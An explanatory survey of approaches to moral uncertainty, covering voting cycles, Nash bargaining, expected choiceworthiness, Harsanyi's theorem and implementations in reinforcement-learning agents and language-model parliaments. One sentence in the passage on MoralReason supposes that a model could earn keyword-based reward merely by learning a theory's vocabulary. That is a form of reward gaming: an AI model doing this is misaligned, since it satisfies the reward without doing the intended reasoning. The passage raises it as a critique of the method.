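| C | Worst | Second | Best |

These rankings produce the same cycle as those of Adler's three advisers, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two-thirds to one-third. The option she picks therefore depends on which pair comes up for a vote.

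Suppose she has A and can pay a small fee to swap it for C. Two-thirds of her delegates vote for the swap. The delegates then vote to pay to swap C for B, and finally to pay to swap B for A. She has A again but has paid three fees, which is worse on every theory that gives money any value. Delegates who foresaw all three votes could refuse the first swap, but then they would have to deliberate about the three votes together.

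My Favourite Option has the same defect, since between two maximising options, the one more likely to be permissible is the one favoured by theories with more combined credence. The choices of Abdullah's parliament can't form a cycle, because one theory holds 70 of the 100 seats. MEC's choices can't either if the exchange rate between theories stays fixed, because each option then has a single total, and these totals rank the options from highest to lowest.

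### Jenny's two choices

Bargaining has a related problem, which appears in the earlier case of the agent who must decide about both a killing and a donation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call her Jenny. In each pair below, the first number is the score on utilitarianism and the second the score on common-sense morality.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce extinction risk | (+10, −10) | (+9, +9) |
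| Support local homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, +10) |

If Jenny takes the choices separately, she faces two options each time, and her theories disagree about which is better. With the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the Nash rule selects a lottery weighted by credence, so she tosses one fair coin to decide about the killing and another to decide about the donation. Each of the four combinations has a one-in-four chance, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. She might kill one person and support homeless people, which scores −9 on both.

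If she takes the choices together, the rule selects letting the two die and donating to reduce extinction risk, which guarantees a score of 9 on both theories. Both theories rank the two coin tosses well below this option. The tosses don't reflect that the killing makes a difference of 19 points on common-sense morality and only 1 on utilitarianism, while the reverse is true of the donation.

With the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the joint choice gives the same compromise for any credence in utilitarianism from 0.05 to 0.95, not only for an even split. At a credence of 0.9, two separate lotteries would have expected scores of 8 on utilitarianism and −8 on common-sense morality, both lower than the compromise's scores.

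My Favourite Theory can lead to an equally bad series of choices. Hänni and Popper (2023) point out in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* that someone who always follows her current favourite may change favourites between decisions. If Jenny leans slightly towards utilitarianism when she decides about the killing, and slightly towards common-sense morality by the time she donates, she kills one person and supports homeless people. She can avoid this by committing permanently to one theory, but then she can't learn from further reflection.

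Under MEC, Jenny makes the same choices either way if the numbers in the table share a unit. She lets the two die because the 19 points at stake on common-sense morality outweigh the 1 on utilitarianism. For the donation, the stakes are higher on utilitarianism, so she follows it instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that the two issues must be separable on each theory, so that the value of the donation doesn't depend on what she did about the killing.

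This advantage comes from the fixed exchange rate, and Jenny loses it if she rescales her theories to have equal variance in each separate choice. Both choices then become ties, so she may kill one person and support homeless people after all. Rescaling over all possible options would prevent this, but she would have to survey them all. Newberry and Ord note that the parliament faces a closely related dilemma over how wide to make its agenda, since delegates who settle one issue at a time can also make a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other series.

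### The cost of deciding everything at once

Thirty yes-or-no choices can be combined in more than a billion ways, and events that Jenny can't predict add more. Her decision about dinner tonight might also depend on what she would be willing to concede thirty years from now.

Utilitarianism also calls for impossible calculations, and few people think this refutes it, but a utilitarian can hope to come close to the right answer by considering only an act's main effects. Jenny can't hope for this if she bargains over one choice at a time, because the separate bargains don't approximate the joint one, however carefully she works out each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore think a usable theory must give much the same answer for many ways of dividing up a person's decisions. They call this *small-world consistency*, where a "small world" is a decision considered apart from the rest of one's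 life.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use the name *decisionism* for their proposal about plans a person can decide on now. They apply it to Jenny and conclude that she should consider her two choices together. This gives the right answer in her case, but only because she knows about both choices. If the chance to donate came as a surprise a year later, she would already have tossed a coin over somebody's life.

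### The independence axiom

Expected utility theory rests on a few axioms about how to rank gambles. One of them, *Independence*, is that if L is better than M, then a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise is better than one that gives M with probability p and N otherwise. The two gambles differ only if the p chance comes up, and then the first gives the better result. For the same reason, swapping one prize for an equally good one shouldn't make a gamble better or worse.

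The Nash rule breaks the independence axiom. Suppose again that the eradication proposal has fallen through and that the disagreement point combines the worst outcomes. Leafleting then gives humans-only utilitarianism no gain and cash transfers give all-species utilitarianism none, so the two grants are tied with a Nash product of zero. Independence implies that if Abdullah has a lottery with a 70% chance of leafleting and a 30% chance of cash transfers, replacing the cash transfers with leafleting leaves him with an equally good option. The lottery should therefore be exactly as good as leafleting for certain, but its Nash product is about 5.4 rather than zero.

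Suppose the coin comes up for leafleting and Abdullah hasn't yet sent the money. His options and credences are the same as before, so the rule again ranks a toss above leafleting. To stop tossing, he needs a further principle for sticking with the first result.

Such a principle makes sense between people. A parent with one sweet and two children can reasonably prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child, and can then refuse to toss again because each child has had a fair chance. But a moral theory can't be treated unfairly. Someone who uses this defence has to explain why Abdullah owes humans-only utilitarianism a chance of winning, which is the same difficulty the ownership model faced over fair shares.

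Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the violation of independence as an objection in itself, since any rule that differs from MEC must break at least one axiom of expected utility theory. Greaves had suspected that the Nash rule might be a version of MEC with an implicit way of putting theories on one scale. The violation rules this out, because every version of MEC satisfies independence.

### The argument from Harsanyi's theorem

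Hänni and Popper turn this difference into an argument against bargaining. They adapt a theorem that Harsanyi proved about societies in 1955, replacing the members of society with moral theories. The argument has three premises:

- Each theory ranks all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes in line with the axioms of expected utility theory. A choiceworthiness function u can therefore represent it, and it ranks lotteries by the expected value of u.
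- The decision-maker's own ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms, so she also has such a function, U.
- If every theory ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does she. This is the *Pareto condition*.

It follows that

U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

where none of the weights c₁ to cₙ is negative. She must therefore choose as if she were maximising one weighted sum of the theories' scores, whatever goes on in her head.

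To see roughly why, we can plot each lottery as a point whose coordinates are its expected scores on the different theories. Two lotteries at the same point score equally on every theory, so by the Pareto condition she ranks them equally. Her evaluation of a lottery therefore depends only on its point. Mixing two lotteries gives a point on the straight line between them, and because she ranks lotteries by expected value, her evaluation changes at a steady rate along that line. Any quantity that changes this way along every straight line is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, so her evaluation is too. The weights can't be negative, because she can't rank a lottery below another if it scores higher on one theory and the same on the rest.

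The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights. My Favourite Theory satisfies it by giving one theory a weight of 1 and the rest 0. MEC satisfies it by using credences as weights, but credences don't appear in the premises, so it doesn't follow that the weights should match them. The claim that they match means little anyway until something fixes the theories' units. Suppose Abdullah adds up his two columns with equal weights, so that eradication wins with 24 points against 20 for each of its rivals. He can still say he follows MEC with credences of 0.7 and 0.3, if he counts one humans-only point as worth 7/3 all-species points. Anyone who gives each theory some credence can redescribe her weights this way.

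The theorem also doesn't settle any single choice between two options on which the theories disagree, because some set of weights favours each option. It requires all of a person's choices to fit one set of weights, and the Nash rule's choices can violate this requirement. Hänni and Popper take two theories with equal credence and a disagreement point of (0, 0). If the options score (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rule selects an even lottery between them. A weighted sum can select a lottery only if the two options are tied, so the theories must have equal weights. If the options score (2, 0) and (0, 1), the rule again selects an even lottery, but a tie now requires the second theory to have twice the weight of the first. Only weights of zero fit both choices, and someone with those weights has no preferences.

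A defender of bargaining has little to gain from rejecting the first premise, because theories that break the axioms cause trouble for MEC as well. She won't want to reject the Pareto condition either, since bargaining means looking for deals that are better for everyone. The remaining premise is that the decision-maker satisfies the axioms, and Hänni and Popper confirm that the Nash rule breaks only independence. They conclude that the rule is irrational, but this won't persuade someone who already thinks that independence doesn't apply to compromises between theories. She does, however, face the same two problems as Abdullah and Jenny: a coin toss can rank above both of its possible results, and separate bargains can together leave every theory worse off.

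She could avoid Jenny's loss by bargaining only once, over a plan for her whole life. But the result of a single Nash bargain always maximises some weighted sum, because no available lottery is better on one theory without being worse on another. If she carried out such a plan, she would therefore act as if she followed MEC, with an exchange rate that the bargain set at the start. The Nash rule differs most from MEC when she bargains over one choice at a time, which is also when it leads to inconsistency.

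### Parliaments that make no deals

The two models also differ less when MEC is recast as a parliament, as Newberry and Ord do. Their parliament uses *range voting*, in which each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins. Delegates may not negotiate or vote tactically. Abdullah's 70 all-species delegates and 30 humans-only delegates would give leafleting 1,400 points, eradication 1,320 and cash transfers 1,000, which is 100 times his expected choiceworthiness figure for each.

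Each way of comparing theories corresponds to a different rule for how the delegates score the options. The delegates might report honestly on a common scale, as they have just done. Or each might have to give 0 to its worst option and 1 to its best. Under that rule, leafleting gets 70 points, eradication 62 and cash transfers 30.

Newberry and Ord admit that if every rule can be described as a parliament, the idea of a parliament may add little. They haven't shown exactly which parliaments match which rules. Hänni and Popper describe moral theories as sub-agents but say they could equally be thought of as advisers. So the imagery alone doesn't distinguish the sub-agent model from the adviser model. The models differ in substance when the theories can make deals whose terms depend on which other options are available or on what would happen without agreement.

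Newberry and Ord argue that some parliaments differ from every version of MEC, because MEC can never choose a compromise that lies below the line joining two extreme options. Their diagram also shows why MEC rarely chooses a compromise just above that line. Under MEC, equally appropriate options lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the credences and the exchange rate. MEC's choice is the first option such a line touches as it slides in from the top right of the diagram. A compromise slightly above the line between the extremes is touched first only for a narrow range of slopes.

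The range can be very narrow. If eradication scored 5.1 instead of 9 on humans-only utilitarianism, it would lie just above the line between leafleting and cash transfers. Abdullah would then choose it under MEC only if his credence in all-species utilitarianism were between about 0.495 and 0.505. The Nash rule, with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, would choose it with certainty only between 0.49 and 0.5, but its probabilities shift gradually outside that range. At a credence of 0.6, it would still give eradication an 80% chance, whereas MEC would choose leafleting.

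If a compromise falls below the line, some lottery over the two extremes is better on both theories, as with the proposal that scored (14, 4). Choosing that compromise therefore violates the Pareto condition, unless lotteries don't count as options.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Newberry and Ord think that avoiding fanaticism almost requires intransitivity, the fault in the voting circle. They rely on Beckstead's argument that every approach to uncertainty is reckless, timid or intransitive. Suppose you can save one life for certain. You could instead take a 99% chance of saving a vastly larger number, then multiply that chance by 0.99 in return for another vast increase, and so on. After about 1,375 such steps, you would have a one-in-a-million chance of saving an unimaginable number of people.

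If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than saving one life for certain, which seems reckless. You could avoid this by refusing one of the steps however much it increases the payoff, but this is the timidity that Beckstead objects to. Or you could accept every step and still deny that the final gamble is better than the first option, but then your preferences are intransitive.

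Beckstead's argument concerns uncertainty about facts, but a similar chain can run through moral theories with ever smaller credence and ever larger stakes. MEC is then reckless, unless one caps the stakes a theory can have, which makes it timid. The trimming that Szabo and colleagues recommend is also timid, because once a theory's credence falls below the cut-off, raising its stakes can't restore its influence. The Nash rule is timid too in Jenny's separate choices, where the odds match her credences whatever the stakes. Newberry and Ord suggest that anyone determined to avoid fanaticism might explore timid approaches to moral uncertainty.

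A defender of the parliament could object that each step in the chain compares stakes across theories, which she thinks makes no sense. If she is right, nobody can say that a step is an improvement. She would then avoid Beckstead's trade-off, but not the circle of votes on A, B and C, which arises from rankings alone.

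## Artificial agents built on these models

A programmer who builds one of these models has to settle details that a philosopher can leave open, such as how often the theories vote and how much information each has about the others. Running the program can then reveal faults that nobody noticed when the rule was only on paper. But nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check the program's choices against, so researchers have judged their programs by their own intuitions about sensible choices, or by how well the output matches ordinary moral opinion.

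### Theories as reward functions

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built what they describe as the first concrete implementation. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Their agent has a separate reward for each moral theory, equal to each action's choiceworthiness under that theory. The programmer sets the credence in each theory in advance.

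Such an agent acts in many small steps, so each theory has to evaluate a step by what follows from it. Ecoffet and Lehman write Qᵢ(s, a) for the expected total choiceworthiness, under theory i, of taking action a in situation s and then following the policy that all the theories jointly produce.

They tested their agents on versions of the trolley problem. In the classic version, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent throws a switch that diverts it into one bystander. The utilitarian score is −1 for each person harmed. The deontological score is −1 for harming the bystander and 0 for doing nothing.

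MEC is easy to program because the agent only has to add up the rewards weighted by credence. With equal credences, the agent throws the switch when X is more than 2. But if the programmer writes the deontological penalty as −10, which represents the same preferences in different units, X has to be more than 11. This is Abdullah's problem with the exchange rate, and the code runs without error either way.

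### Votes with a budget

To avoid choosing a rate, Ecoffet and Lehman looked for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its units. In *Nash voting*, each theory is a separate learner with the same budget of votes, which it can spend at every step for or against any action. The program multiplies the votes by the theory's credence, takes the action with the highest total and deducts what each learner spent. The learners train against one another, each to get the best result for its own theory. This is an unusually literal sub-agent model, with neural networks in place of imaginary delegates.

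Nash voting is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. It has little to do with the Nash bargaining solution, since it has no agreements and no disagreement point. Its outcome can be worse for every theory than some available alternative.

Ecoffet and Lehman scale each theory's votes by credence rather than its budget, because scaling the budgets can make the result depend on how one counts theories. Suppose that casting v votes uses v² of a theory's budget. A utilitarian budget of 0.6 then allows about 0.77 votes and a deontological budget of 0.4 allows about 0.63, so utilitarianism wins. If the programmer divides deontology into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each, the two versions can cast about 0.89 votes in total, and deontology wins.

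Their other method, *variance voting*, rules out tactics. A theory's votes must match its Q-values, except that it may shift them all by the same amount or stretch them. Suppose again that the cost of a vote is its square. A shift never changes which action wins, so the cheapest choice for a theory is to centre its votes on zero. It then stretches them until it has spent the whole budget. Since all the budgets are equal, every theory ends up with the same variance, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

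C₁ × (Q₁(s, a) − μ₁(s)) / σ₁ + C₂ × (Q₂(s, a) − μ₂(s)) / σ₂ + …

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, μᵢ(s) is the average of its Q-values in situation s, and σᵢ is the square root of their average variance over the situations the agent meets. Ecoffet and Lehman prove this under the simplifying assumption that the sequence of situations is fixed. The proof connects the two models of moral uncertainty, because once the sub-agents can no longer vote tactically, a single judge can do the whole calculation from their reports.

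### Four trolley problems

The agents lived in small grids, and X varied from 1 to 10. Each of the four tests exposed a different weakness:

| Test | What it adds | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | A switch and one bystander | Ignores X | Responds to X |
| Double | A compromise option | Almost never compromises | Compromises when credences are close |
| Guard | A lie the agent must tell before it can push a man | Almost always avoids a pointless lie | Almost always avoids a pointless lie |
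| Doomsday | A disastrous option that neither theory favours | Unaffected | Switches less often |

In the classic test, each Nash voter spends its whole budget on its favourite action, however little it has at stake, so the theory with more credence always wins. When Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a single budget for two trolley problems, without telling it how many people the second would endanger, the voters learned to save votes for whichever problem mattered more. The moral parliament becomes sensitive to stakes in the same way when it has a second issue to decide.

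Variance voting responded to X even in a single problem, because Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over many situations. Equalising it over just the two options would have ignored X. In a simplified calculation with one decision per episode and X varying from 1 to 10, the utilitarian σ is about 2.6 and the deontological σ is 0.5. With equal credences, the agent should throw the switch when X is more than about 6.2. Danger to nine people counts for more than danger to three because the scale reflects typical stakes and doesn't change with each choice. The drawback is that the verdict depends on which situations the programmer included in training.

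The double problem offers three options. Pushing a large man onto the track scores −1 on utilitarianism and −4 on deontology, throwing the switch scores −2 and −1, and doing nothing scores −X and 0. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose to throw the switch, even though that looks like a good compromise when the credences in the two theories are close. With X at 10 and the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the Nash *bargaining* solution would instead throw the switch with certainty at any utilitarian credence from 0.25 to about 0.89.

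Nash voting sometimes produced compromises when Ecoffet and Lehman trained each learner without information about which theory it would face. They conclude that tactical voting partly caused the earlier failure to compromise. Like Bostrom's delegates, these learners became more accommodating when they had less information about their situation.

The guard problem tests consistency over time. A guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie before it can push him. Lying without then pushing is worse than doing nothing under deontology, and no better under utilitarianism. Yet an agent trained by *Q-learning*, a standard method, often lied and then didn't push. Q-learning values each step as if the theory in question would also control the next one. The utilitarian part therefore voted heavily for the lie, as if the push would follow, and then lost the vote on pushing. Ecoffet and Lehman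 avoided this by training each theory on the actions the agent actually takes. Philosophers who treat an option as a complete plan would be unlikely to find this fault, because it arises only when theories share control from one step to the next.

In the doomsday problem, the agent can also trigger a catastrophe that scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. Neither theory favours this option, but it stretches the utilitarian scale more than the deontological one, as the rat experiments stretched Abdullah's. In the simplified calculation, with ten people on the track, the agent now needs a credence in utilitarianism of about 0.78 to throw the switch, up from about 0.37. The agent could delete options that are worst on every theory, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this would no longer remove doomsday if the agent had even a tiny credence in a third theory that favoured it.

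They also considered choosing a theory by lottery but rejected it for a reason that matters more for machines than for people. If a theory with 0.1% credence recommends pressing a disastrous button and the agent holds a new lottery at each step, it has about a 63% chance of pressing the button within 1,000 steps. Holding one lottery for the agent's whole life would reduce the risk, but different teams may deploy many agents, each with its own lottery.

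These experiments show how a rule can fail, but they are weaker evidence of how often it will. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once. Where training was unstable, they presented the result they thought best represented the equilibrium. They also decided beforehand that a successful agent would respond to stakes, compromise, and ignore irrelevant options. Someone who thinks deontology forbids killing the bystander however many people are on the other track would regard the agent's sensitivity to X as a fault.

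### Scores from language models

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, applied MEC to written descriptions of actions. They trained three copies of DeBERTa, a language model, on parts of a dataset called ETHICS that deal with utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. A program rescaled the three models' scores to equal variance and added them up with equal weights, since a survey had found that philosophers support the three families of theory about equally. They then tested the program on the dataset's separate collection of commonsense judgements:

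| Model | Agreement with commonsense labels |
|---|---|
| Deontology alone | 71.5% |
| Utilitarianism alone | 76.5% |
| Virtue ethics alone | 77.1% |
| The three combined by MEC | 82.3% |

The combination was clearly more accurate, but this is little evidence that MEC is a good response to moral uncertainty. Combining noisy classifiers usually improves accuracy on any task. If three classifiers with those accuracies made errors independently, a simple majority vote among them would be right about 84% of the time. Takeshita and colleagues rescaled the scores over the available options, so when there are only two options, their version of MEC reduces to a majority vote, except in ties.

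They also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to compare the program with Delphi, a system trained on about 1.7 million commonsense judgements. On the 16 pairs of actions that the students could evaluate, the program gave acceptable answers for 14 and Delphi for 13, too small a difference to show that either was better. All three thought neither system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons.

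Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the training data represent the theories only roughly. The utilitarian labels, for instance, came from crowdworkers who judged the well-being of the person in each sentence, not of everyone affected. The commonsense test has a deeper problem, because they used moral theories on the grounds that common sense may be mistaken. A system that matched common sense perfectly would have lost the advantage they sought.

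Later work moved to general-purpose language models and more complex tasks. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) start with an agent that has already learned a task. They ask GPT-4o-mini to rate the agent's possible actions from consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice perspectives. The combined ratings become an extra reward that steers the agent as it continues to learn.

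Dubey and colleagues treat the perspectives as sensors, borrowing a method that engineers use to combine readings from instruments that may be faulty. They measure the conflict between two sets of ratings, m and n, as

H((m + n)/2) − ½H(m) − ½H(n)

where H is Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. Suppose that four perspectives give 0.9 to stopping and 0.1 to going on, and the fifth gives 0.1 and 0.9. The four have no conflict with one another, while the fifth has a conflict of about 0.53 with each of them. On average, it is four times as far from the other perspectives as they are, so the method trusts it least.

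This makes sense for thermometers, since one that disagrees with four others is probably broken, but a moral theory can disagree with the rest and still be true. The adjusted weights come from agreement and information content, not from anyone's credence in the theories. They also depend on how the programmer divides up ethics. If the programmer listed four varieties of consequentialism and one deontological view, deontology would look like the faulty sensor.

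Dubey and colleagues compared their method with majority voting, averaging, and taking the strongest rating, and report improved consistency and adaptability. Both properties are useful, but an agent can have them and still be consistently mistaken. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, adds that the moral ratings affect only how the agent pursues its task, not whether it should pursue it. An agent told to launch a weather balloon might pick the least bad site even if every site required destroying a village's only source of clean water.

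*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that is closer to a judge with several human advisers. The method collects moral scores from several language models, estimates how reliable each model is and combines the scores accordingly. But without correct answers to check against, it has to infer reliability from how well the scores agree, so models that shared a prejudice would seem reliable.

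### Models that argue for different theories

In *Automated Parliaments* (2023), Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler set out to build Bostrom's parliament from language models. They designed delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, each made up of three models. A *generator* drafts an answer to a moral question, a *modifier* rewrites the other delegates' drafts, and an *evaluator* scores every final version from 0 to 1 by its own theory's standard. The answer with the highest credence-weighted score wins.

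In their example, twenty people on a desert island have to share limited food. The deontological delegate proposes equal shares, the utilitarian delegate proposes larger shares for productive people, and the virtue ethicist proposes favouring the needy. After two rounds of changes, one draft gives everyone some food, puts the needy first and uses the rest to reward work. In training, a modifier earns a bonus for producing the winning version only if its own evaluator still approves of that version. This discourages the modifier from aiming only for majority support.

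The delegates act as sub-agents while they revise one another's drafts, because each tries to shape an answer that the others will accept. At the end they become advisers, and a simple judge adds up their scores. This step is MEC with each theory's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, much like Newberry and Ord's parliament with range voting.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluation stage. They report a loss (a measure of error) 57.3% lower than a baseline model's. But that model had to give a single score without seeing any examples, while the parliament's evaluators saw several. The examples alone might explain much of the improvement, and the test doesn't show whether negotiation between the delegates produces better answers.

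A delegate must also represent its theory faithfully. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to reason as utilitarians, deontologists or virtue ethicists. Part of the reward comes from keywords in the model's reasoning, and *MoralReason* acknowledges that this may miss moral nuance. A model could presumably earn some of that reward just by learning a theory's vocabulary.

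*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes ADEPT, in which language models play characters such as a consequentialist, a deontologist and a disability rights advocate. In the main demonstration, a panel debates which patients should get scarce ventilators. An article on the Uehiro Oxford blog presents ADEPT as a laboratory for moral reasoning rather than an oracle, so its characters are advisers to whoever reads the debate. The article warns that the choice of characters "drives everything", because some injustices may never come up if no character on the panel would notice them.

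The rules of a debate between models also affect their moral judgments, according to *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). In one of its set-ups, two models take turns giving a verdict and reasons, and the debate ends as soon as they agree. The instructions don't assign either model a moral theory, so this is closer to a conversation between two advisers than to a moral parliament. Under a stopping rule like this, any agreement ends the debate, however the models reach it, so a model that gives way easily will end many debates early.

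### A robot that doubts its own forecasts

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, move the firefighting robot's choice between two rooms to a hospital in a country under military blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot predicts that the blockade will continue, so its utilitarian calculation favours saving the insulin. With more time and computing power, it would have found that the blockade will probably end soon.

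Szabo and Modgil propose that the robot should lower its credence in a theory for actions it can't reliably evaluate by that theory. The robot multiplies each credence by a reliability factor between 0 and 1, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. Suppose it starts with 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, and for the left room the utilitarian forecast has a reliability of 0.1 and the deontological evaluation has a reliability of 1. The products are 0.06 and 0.4, so its credences for the left room become about 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room, where both evaluations are reliable, they stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

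Giving each action its own credences has a strange consequence. In another version, the robot is unsure between act utilitarianism, which requires it to calculate the consequences of every act, and two-level utilitarianism, which requires it to follow established rules and calculate only where no rule applies. The second theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, so evaluating the right room under that theory requires no forecast. The other three evaluations depend on poor forecasts and each have a reliability of 0.1.

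| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

MEC now sends the robot to the right room, although the left room is better on both theories. This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires a rule to rank one option above another if the first is better on every theory. It couldn't happen if the robot used the same credences for both rooms. The left room is one point better on each theory, so it would then win by one point whatever the credences were.

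Szabo and Modgil prove that the problem extends well beyond MEC. It affects any rule that, given suitable credences for each option, can rank one option above another whenever the first option's score on some theory is higher than the second's score on the same or a different theory. The method of adjusting credences must also be flexible enough to produce those credences. The proof puts nearly all the credence for the worse option on the theory that scores it highly, and nearly all the credence for the better option on a theory that scores it low.

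They argue that the result is a form of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Their example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women did better than men in individual departments but worse overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Suppose one department admits 90% of women and 80% of men, and another admits 30% of women and 20% of men. If four-fifths of the men apply to the first and four-fifths of the women apply to the second, the university admits 68% of the men and only 42% of the women. The theories correspond to the departments, the rooms to the men and women, and the credences to the shares of applications.

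Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation isn't necessarily a fault and that the weak Pareto principle may be too strict when context matters. The comparison explains how the reversal arises, but it doesn't show that the robot should act on the combined figures. To judge whether a woman would have a better chance if she were a man, one would look at the rates for the department she is applying to, not the overall rates.

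The reversal also depends on the zero point of each theory's scale. Subtracting 3 from both two-level scores makes them 1 and 0, the same as the act utilitarian scores, and the left room then wins by 1 to 0. This change would not affect the ranking under ordinary MEC. But when the credences differ between actions, the theories need a common zero as well as a common unit, as they do for trimming and medians.

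Another difficulty is that a bad forecast is a reason to doubt the facts rather than the moral theory. Suppose the left room scores 1 and 4 on the two theories if the blockade lasts, and 0 on both if it ends soon. If the robot thinks these equally likely, the left room's expected scores are 0.5 and 2. With fixed credences of 0.6 and 0.4, its expected choiceworthiness is 1.1, against 1.2 for the right room. The robot still saves the patient, but two-level utilitarianism now favours the right room, so the robot no longer overrides a unanimous verdict. A small robot in a burning building may have no time to estimate those odds and may need a shortcut like Szabo and Modgil's. The discount would then measure how badly the robot forecasts blockades rather than how likely utilitarianism is to be true.

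## When people disagree over whose values to follow

The programmers who built these agents chose the credences. A system that serves many people raises a different problem, because its users may disagree about morality even if none of them is in much doubt. If 70% of the users accept one theory and 30% accept another, a designer can put 0.7 and 0.3 into the same formulas that Abdullah used for his own doubts. But these numbers are shares of a population rather than degrees of belief, and a rule that suits one may not suit the other.

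### Shares of a population

Suppose the £100,000 belongs to an association of 1,000 members, who have each paid in £100, and Abdullah is only its secretary. Of the members, 700 are convinced all-species utilitarians and 300 are convinced humans-only utilitarians. The two columns of the grant table now show how each group scores the proposals. The calculation that gave expected choiceworthiness now gives the average score per member, which is still 14 for leafleting, 13.2 for eradication and 10 for cash transfers.

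Unlike theories, members can misreport their views. If the 300 rate eradication at 12 instead of 9, its average rises to 14.1 and it beats leafleting. The 700 can respond by exaggerating too. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the same tactic among people who rate a chatbot's responses from 0 to 10. Someone who thinks a response deserves a 3, and expects two others to give it a 6, can give it a 0 so that the average is 4 instead of 5, which is closer to her real rating.

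Taking the median defeats this tactic, because the median is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0. But votes outside a majority still don't affect the median, so the 300 have no influence on the result. Conitzer and colleagues add that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting. Voters have less opportunity to misreport to their advantage when they know little about one another, but a designer often can't guarantee that. Newberry and Ord could stipulate that their delegates were honest and uninformed because their parliament was imaginary.

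Members can also leave. If the 300 withdraw their £30,000 and give it to cash transfers, while the 700 spend the rest on leafleting, the result is the split that the ownership model used as its disagreement point. In that model the split was an assumption about imaginary agents, but here it is what will happen if the talks fail. The 300 have a claim to the money because they paid it in.

The Nash formula also becomes easier to justify. Lloyd thought there was too little reason for its unequal exponents when the parties were theories. With 1,000 people, Nash's original rule, which treats all parties equally, is enough. It multiplies everyone's gains together, and because gains are identical within the groups of 700 and 300, it ranks the options exactly as exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 do. With the 70/30 split as the disagreement point, the result is again about 59% for leafleting and 41% for eradication,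 which is better for both groups than splitting up.

Finally, members, unlike theories, can complain of unfairness. If leafleting won every year, the 300 could object that they kept paying and never influenced anything. But a villager who misses out on a cash transfer may have a stronger complaint than any member.

It would also be a mistake to turn the shares straight into credences, because a 70% share need not justify a credence of 0.7. Suppose Abdullah has no view of his own and treats the members as independent advisers, each with a 55% chance of being right. A margin of 400 members multiplies the odds in favour of all-species utilitarianism by (55/45)^400, which is more than 10^34, so he should be practically certain of it. If the members all took their opinions from the same two newspapers, the majority should hardly move him.

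### Whether there is a right answer

Outvoted people don't always have grounds for complaint. Mulligan, in *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, contrasts friends choosing a restaurant with doctors choosing a treatment. The friends want different things and none of them is mistaken, so the aim is to treat them fairly. The doctors all want to save the patient, and only one of two treatments will work, so the aim is to find out which one.

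In Mulligan's example, two junior doctors each have a 70% chance of choosing the right treatment and a specialist has an 85% chance. If their errors are independent, the best method gives each doctor a vote proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of being right. The junior doctors' votes are then worth 0.847 each, or 1.69 together, and the specialist's is worth 1.73, so the group should always follow the specialist. Mulligan thinks it would be irrational and immoral of the junior doctors to call this unfair, because giving them more say would work against the patient. The difference is small in this case, since a simple majority vote would be right 84.7% of the time, compared with 85% for the specialist.

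The adviser model suits disputes like the doctors', where each opinion is evidence. The formula for the votes is the same one Abdullah used to work out how far two philosophers' reports should shift his odds. In the restaurant dispute, a judge has nothing to estimate, because no preference is more accurate than another. Bargaining suits that dispute better, since each friend has something to concede and can refuse to come.

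Mulligan argues that most political disputes, and possibly all of them, are more like the doctors'. If an alderman persuades a city's residents to spend $10 million on whichever would make the city happier, its libraries or a new ballet company, the choice has a right answer, even though it may seem to be a clash of tastes. Both sides of the abortion debate already think their question has one. Mulligan says that even a thin common aim, such as choosing the just policy, is enough. He imagines Sally, who has studied abortion as carefully as anyone could. If the government offered to let her set the policy alone, he thinks she should decline because a collective process is more likely to be right, even if she expects it to reach an answer she considers wrong.

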